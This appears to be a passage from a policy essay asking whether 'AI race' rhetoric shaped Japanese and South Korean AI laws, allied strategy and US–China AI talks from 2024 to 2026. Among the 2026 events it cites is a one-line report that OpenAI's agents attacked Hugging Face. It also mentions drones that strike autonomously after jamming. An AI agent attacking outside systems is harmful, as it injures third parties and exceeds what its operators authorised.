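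### Japan and South Korea: two new laws

Japan and South Korea each adopted a general AI law while talk of an AI race was growing stronger in Washington, and neither law looks much like what a country would do if it were racing.

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025. The law set up an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and is mainly meant to promote research and use. Companies are asked to cooperate with the government but face no fines if they don't. Officials said Japan lagged in both developing and using AI and should become the easiest country in the world in which to do either. That goal is competitive, but the plan is to get more Japanese people and companies to use AI, which they could do without the United States or China becoming less successful.

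South Korea's National Assembly went further, passing the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems and of the largest models. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

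South Korean leaders want their country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. The goal ranks countries, as a race does, but it concedes the first two places. A government aiming for third has no reason to fear, as Washington does, that anything short of first place means being dominated. South Korea's AI law is weak, but it added new safety duties while the country was trying to climb the rankings. This makes it a small counterexample to the prediction that competitive governments would cut regulation.

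Among America's partners, Ukraine shows the clearest sign that speed may win over caution. More than 200 Ukrainian companies help to make AI-powered drones, some of which can lock onto a target and strike it after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. According to *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Ukraine says a person still confirms each strike. Späth expects battlefield pressure to end that practice before long. Ukraine is hurrying because it is fighting the Russian army, and it would have the same reason to hurry if nobody had ever spoken of a US–China race.

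### A race for two

In June 2026 the University of Cambridge published a new version of the warning that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written there in 2017. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) includes essays by economists, historians, a former Japanese foreign minister and the French organisers of the Paris summit. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of the same title (2026), the contributors think the framing matters less for its accuracy than for "its ability to become self-fulfilling".

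Verity Harding, who leads the project and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, accepts that countries will compete over AI but, like Pascal and Hwang in 2019, objects to the idea of a finish line. She argues in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* that since nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule left is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She prefers to compare AI with the space race, in which rivals agreed on rules through diplomacy. The White House had used the same comparison a year earlier, but as an example of American victory.

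Harding's account, like Scharre's similar one from 2019, describes how leaders would behave if they believed they were in a life-or-death race. The weakness of both is that the allied governments don't seem to believe they are in one. The collection is more original on what the framing does to countries outside the contest. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) that the framing is "actively harmful" to middle powers because it turns AI policy into a choice of sides. She thinks they need to know in detail where they depend on foreign chips, models and data, and to have a plan for reducing the worst of those dependencies.

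Coyle thinks people may be projecting a contest between companies onto states. The leading AI firms are fighting over market share, which is close to zero-sum, whereas countries can all grow richer from the same technology. She also calls British policy incoherent, because Britain chose AI as an industry in which its own companies should grow while signalling that it would go easier on the dominant technology firms they would have to compete with. She relates this to pressure from Washington, which gives its technology giants political support. If she is right, American power has influenced British policy more directly than the idea of a race has.

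One contributor, the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro, comes close to defending the fear of falling behind. He uses Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence when they are complacent about new technology. Clifford had made much the same argument to the British government. Telling such countries that there is no race could also do harm if they concluded that they could take their time.

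Späth offers a way to reconcile the two positions. In a study written as part of a cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, he argues that there are two contests. For the United States and China, AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post", and the loss from coming second grows over time. Other countries are in a more forgiving contest, because they can get most of what they want from AI without building the most advanced models. He thinks many governments mistakenly try to compete at the frontier when they should be managing their dependence on those who lead it.

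Späth's main evidence is what he calls the rubber-band effect. Leading companies pull ahead, and then developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, catch up. He cites research that catching up now takes three to six months, compared with more than six in early 2024. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. A middle power can adapt the cheaper model to its own language and needs for a fraction of the original's cost.

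The two halves of this argument are in tension. If others can copy a leading model within months, being first is worth less to Washington and Beijing too, and Späth himself says that distillation erodes the American advantage. His claim that the US–China race is winner-take-all would be true only if a short lead were enough to secure a permanent one, which he asserts more than he shows. His argument about middle powers is better supported. It resembles CERRE's advice that the EU should build an alternative with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, for which AI matters more as an input to the whole economy than as a geopolitical goal.

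Späth cautions that the rubber band is a pattern of the recent past, not a law. American companies have begun to share information about attempts to distil their models, and if they find a reliable way to prevent it, countries that rely on open models could be left behind. Those countries would then find it much harder to avoid choosing a side, and Vance's offer of partnership would look much more attractive than it did in Paris.

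## Whether race talk prevented US–China cooperation

Ryan Hass and Zach Balin predicted in 2019 that if governments saw each other's advances in AI as losses for themselves, they would have little reason to work together on shared problems. American and Chinese officials have since discussed AI under both Biden, whose public language was fairly mild, and Trump, who sought dominance. If the prediction is right, the two countries should have cooperated less under Trump.

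| Date | Meeting | Result on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Exchange of views | Separate written summaries |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in both governments' summaries |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Intention to hold official AI talks | Officials' remarks |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Written, in both governments' statements |
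| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions | Press reports and a spoken account by the US treasury secretary |

### Geneva and Lima

The Geneva talks resulted from a November 2023 summit where Biden and Xi agreed that their experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials linked to the 2022 chip rules, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" but reported no agreement.

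Each government also published a complaint. Keaten and Chan (2024) report in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". Beijing had previously criticized the export controls on chips, and Biden had also restricted American investment in Chinese AI. So China was objecting to American policy rather than rhetoric.

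Paul Scharre had suggested that the two countries start with human control of nuclear weapons, which he called "a low bar to clear", as Keaten (2024) reported in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. The United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in any use of nuclear weapons, but China's military had not made the same promise.

Another six months passed before Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. In a briefing transcribed by The American Presidency Project, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made such a statement before and that it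 showed they could manage risk "even with competition".

The delay seems to have had little to do with talk of an AI race. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. The statement repeated existing US policy, so it shows that governments competing over AI can agree on something that requires them to give up almost nothing. That is a weak test of the prediction.

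### Eighteen months without talks

In May 2024, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. That is roughly what happened for more than a year. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China suggested AI as an area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth. According to CNAS (2026), there had been no follow-up by early May 2026.

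This gap is the best evidence that race talk did harm. It began when Trump made dominance official policy, and "Winning the Race" was published during it. China raised the subject in that period, so Chinese reluctance alone doesn't explain the silence.

But the two countries were also fighting a trade war. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang describes "dizzying" confrontations in the spring of 2025, followed by about six months of de-escalation before the Beijing summit. Governments that are raising tariffs on each other tend not to open new talks on any subject. No American official appears to have said publicly that the US did not follow up China's suggestion because of the AI race.

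### Talking and racing in 2026

Talks came back quickly in May 2026. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying, "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking." He wanted a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed the plan only in vague terms.

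The two sides gave different accounts of what they had agreed in Beijing. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, the leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Pete Hegseth said they had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together. According to Mitchell's *Hegseth* (2026), he wanted both guardrails and an American advantage, and called this a "competing tension".

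American officials did not tone down their language to make the talks easier. In late June Bessent, who was leading the talks, said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). On 13 September, less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington ended, Trump said that whoever wins AI wins.

Xi's visit nevertheless produced the most substantial result so far. On its last day, 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. China confirmed both the next day, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)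 and in a government statement.

The agreement exists in writing, but as two parallel announcements that use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, calls it AI throughout.

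The channel matters more than the name because it could reduce the danger that one government mistakes an accident for an attack, which is close to what Hass and Balin feared in a crisis. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither announcement limits what either country may build.

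The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced vaguer results. Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Xi again wanted AI kept under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

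Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no contradiction, because a rule about launching military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

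Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how this agreement would work. If it were real, the promise would go well beyond the nuclear one, since it would also cover conventional weapons. But it is much vaguer, because a commander is "involved" whether they examine each target or approve a list of a hundred chosen by a machine. The Lima sentence is a firmer commitment because both governments put it in their written summaries, while this promise was described in a television interview.

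### What race talk cost

Race talk also harmed some people who were not at these summits. Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai in 2025 that Trump's Action Plan had created difficulties for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. Cooperation depends partly on such advocates, because a government is more likely to negotiate about safety if someone inside it is asking for safety. But even if the argument for guardrails within China suffered, Beijing kept seeking talks. It published a plan for international AI governance days after the Action Plan and proposed cooperation to Trump that October.

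In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Transformer, which describes the episode, also quotes a post in which Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard.

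Within about a week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in charge. The attacks on Sanders evidently did not prevent the administration from doing much of what he had recommended. They may still have discouraged less prominent members of Congress, though nobody has shown this. A president known for wanting to win can meet Xi three times in a year with less risk of looking soft on China than a left-wing senator takes by sharing a panel with two scientists. Reagan was similarly able to negotiate with the Soviet Union after calling it an "evil empire". Race talk may therefore limit who can propose cooperation more than it limits cooperation.

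Chinese officials eventually objected to American rhetoric as well as American actions. On 14 September 2026 Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes his remarks as a response to rhetoric such as Dario Amodei's argument that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. Guo's statement is the clearest official Chinese complaint about race talk cited here. Twelve days after he made it, Beijing confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel.

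### Three explanations

Contacts between the United States and China became rarer in 2025, as would be expected if hardening race rhetoric delayed cooperation. But they resumed in 2026 even though the rhetoric had not softened, and there is no documented case of anyone refusing a proposal because of the race. The rhetoric may have lengthened the gap in contacts, but the trade war alone could account for most of it.

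The record better fits the view that rhetoric made little difference. On that view, AI talks should have followed the general state of relations and produced about equally modest results whatever the language. The Geneva and Lima meetings came out of Biden's efforts to steady the relationship, and the talks under Trump came out of a trade truce. The September summit also extended that truce by two months and produced a plan for better crisis communication between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report that found no major breakthroughs. Trump's language was harsher than Biden's, but the dialogue and incident channel that came during his presidency amount to at least as much as the exchange of views and the sentence about nuclear weapons under Biden.

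The weakness of this explanation is that none of these agreements required much of either country. Race talk might prevent agreements that would slow either country down, such as limits on training new models, without preventing a telephone line. If it kept officials from even proposing such limits, there would be no failed proposals to count. Trump's opposition to limits doesn't settle whether race talk was responsible, because he also disliked regulation at home.

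The remaining possibility is that fear brought the governments together. If they feared AI itself, talks should have followed alarming events and dealt with the same dangers. This happened in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the next month Bessent talked about keeping such models from nonstate actors. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer. Martin says the attack, a report on attempted misuse of AI for bioweapons research, and warnings from Anthropic's own researchers had alarmed the public by mid-September. The governments then set up a channel for incidents. The summits would probably have happened anyway, but these events explain well why AI was on the agenda. They can't explain Geneva or Lima, which came earlier.

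Fear of the race is a less convincing explanation for the talks. Governments that feared a race should have discussed the pace of development and how to verify restraint, as the superpowers eventually did with missiles, but there is no sign that they did. Biden's officials did describe the Geneva talks as part of managing competition, which is a milder form of the same idea. In May 2026, however, Bessent gave nearly the opposite reason. He did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, and he expected to write American practices and values into the rules. He may have been reassuring critics at home. If he meant it, confidence that America was ahead made talks acceptable to Washington, and claims that it was falling behind would have been more likely to prevent them.

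The incidents of 2026 therefore best explain the timing and subject of the recent talks, and the general state of US–China relations explains most of the rest. Hass and Balin were wrong if they meant that race framing would prevent official cooperation, but a weaker prediction, that it would keep cooperation shallow, could still be right.

Race talk could also have prevented cooperation indirectly, by helping to produce the chip controls that China complained about in Geneva. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a loop in which American controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, the Chinese company DeepSeek built an impressive model with it, and American officials treated the model as a reason for more controls. Chinese state media called the controls an attempt to strangle China's industry.

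Some specialists think a safety dialogue requires looser controls, while others think it requires keeping or tightening them, Domino Theory reports. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips were still in dispute at Shenzhen, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the newest restrictions to strain the truce. Those restrictions also covered chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department had announced them on the Monday of that week, but Xi still met Trump on the Thursday.
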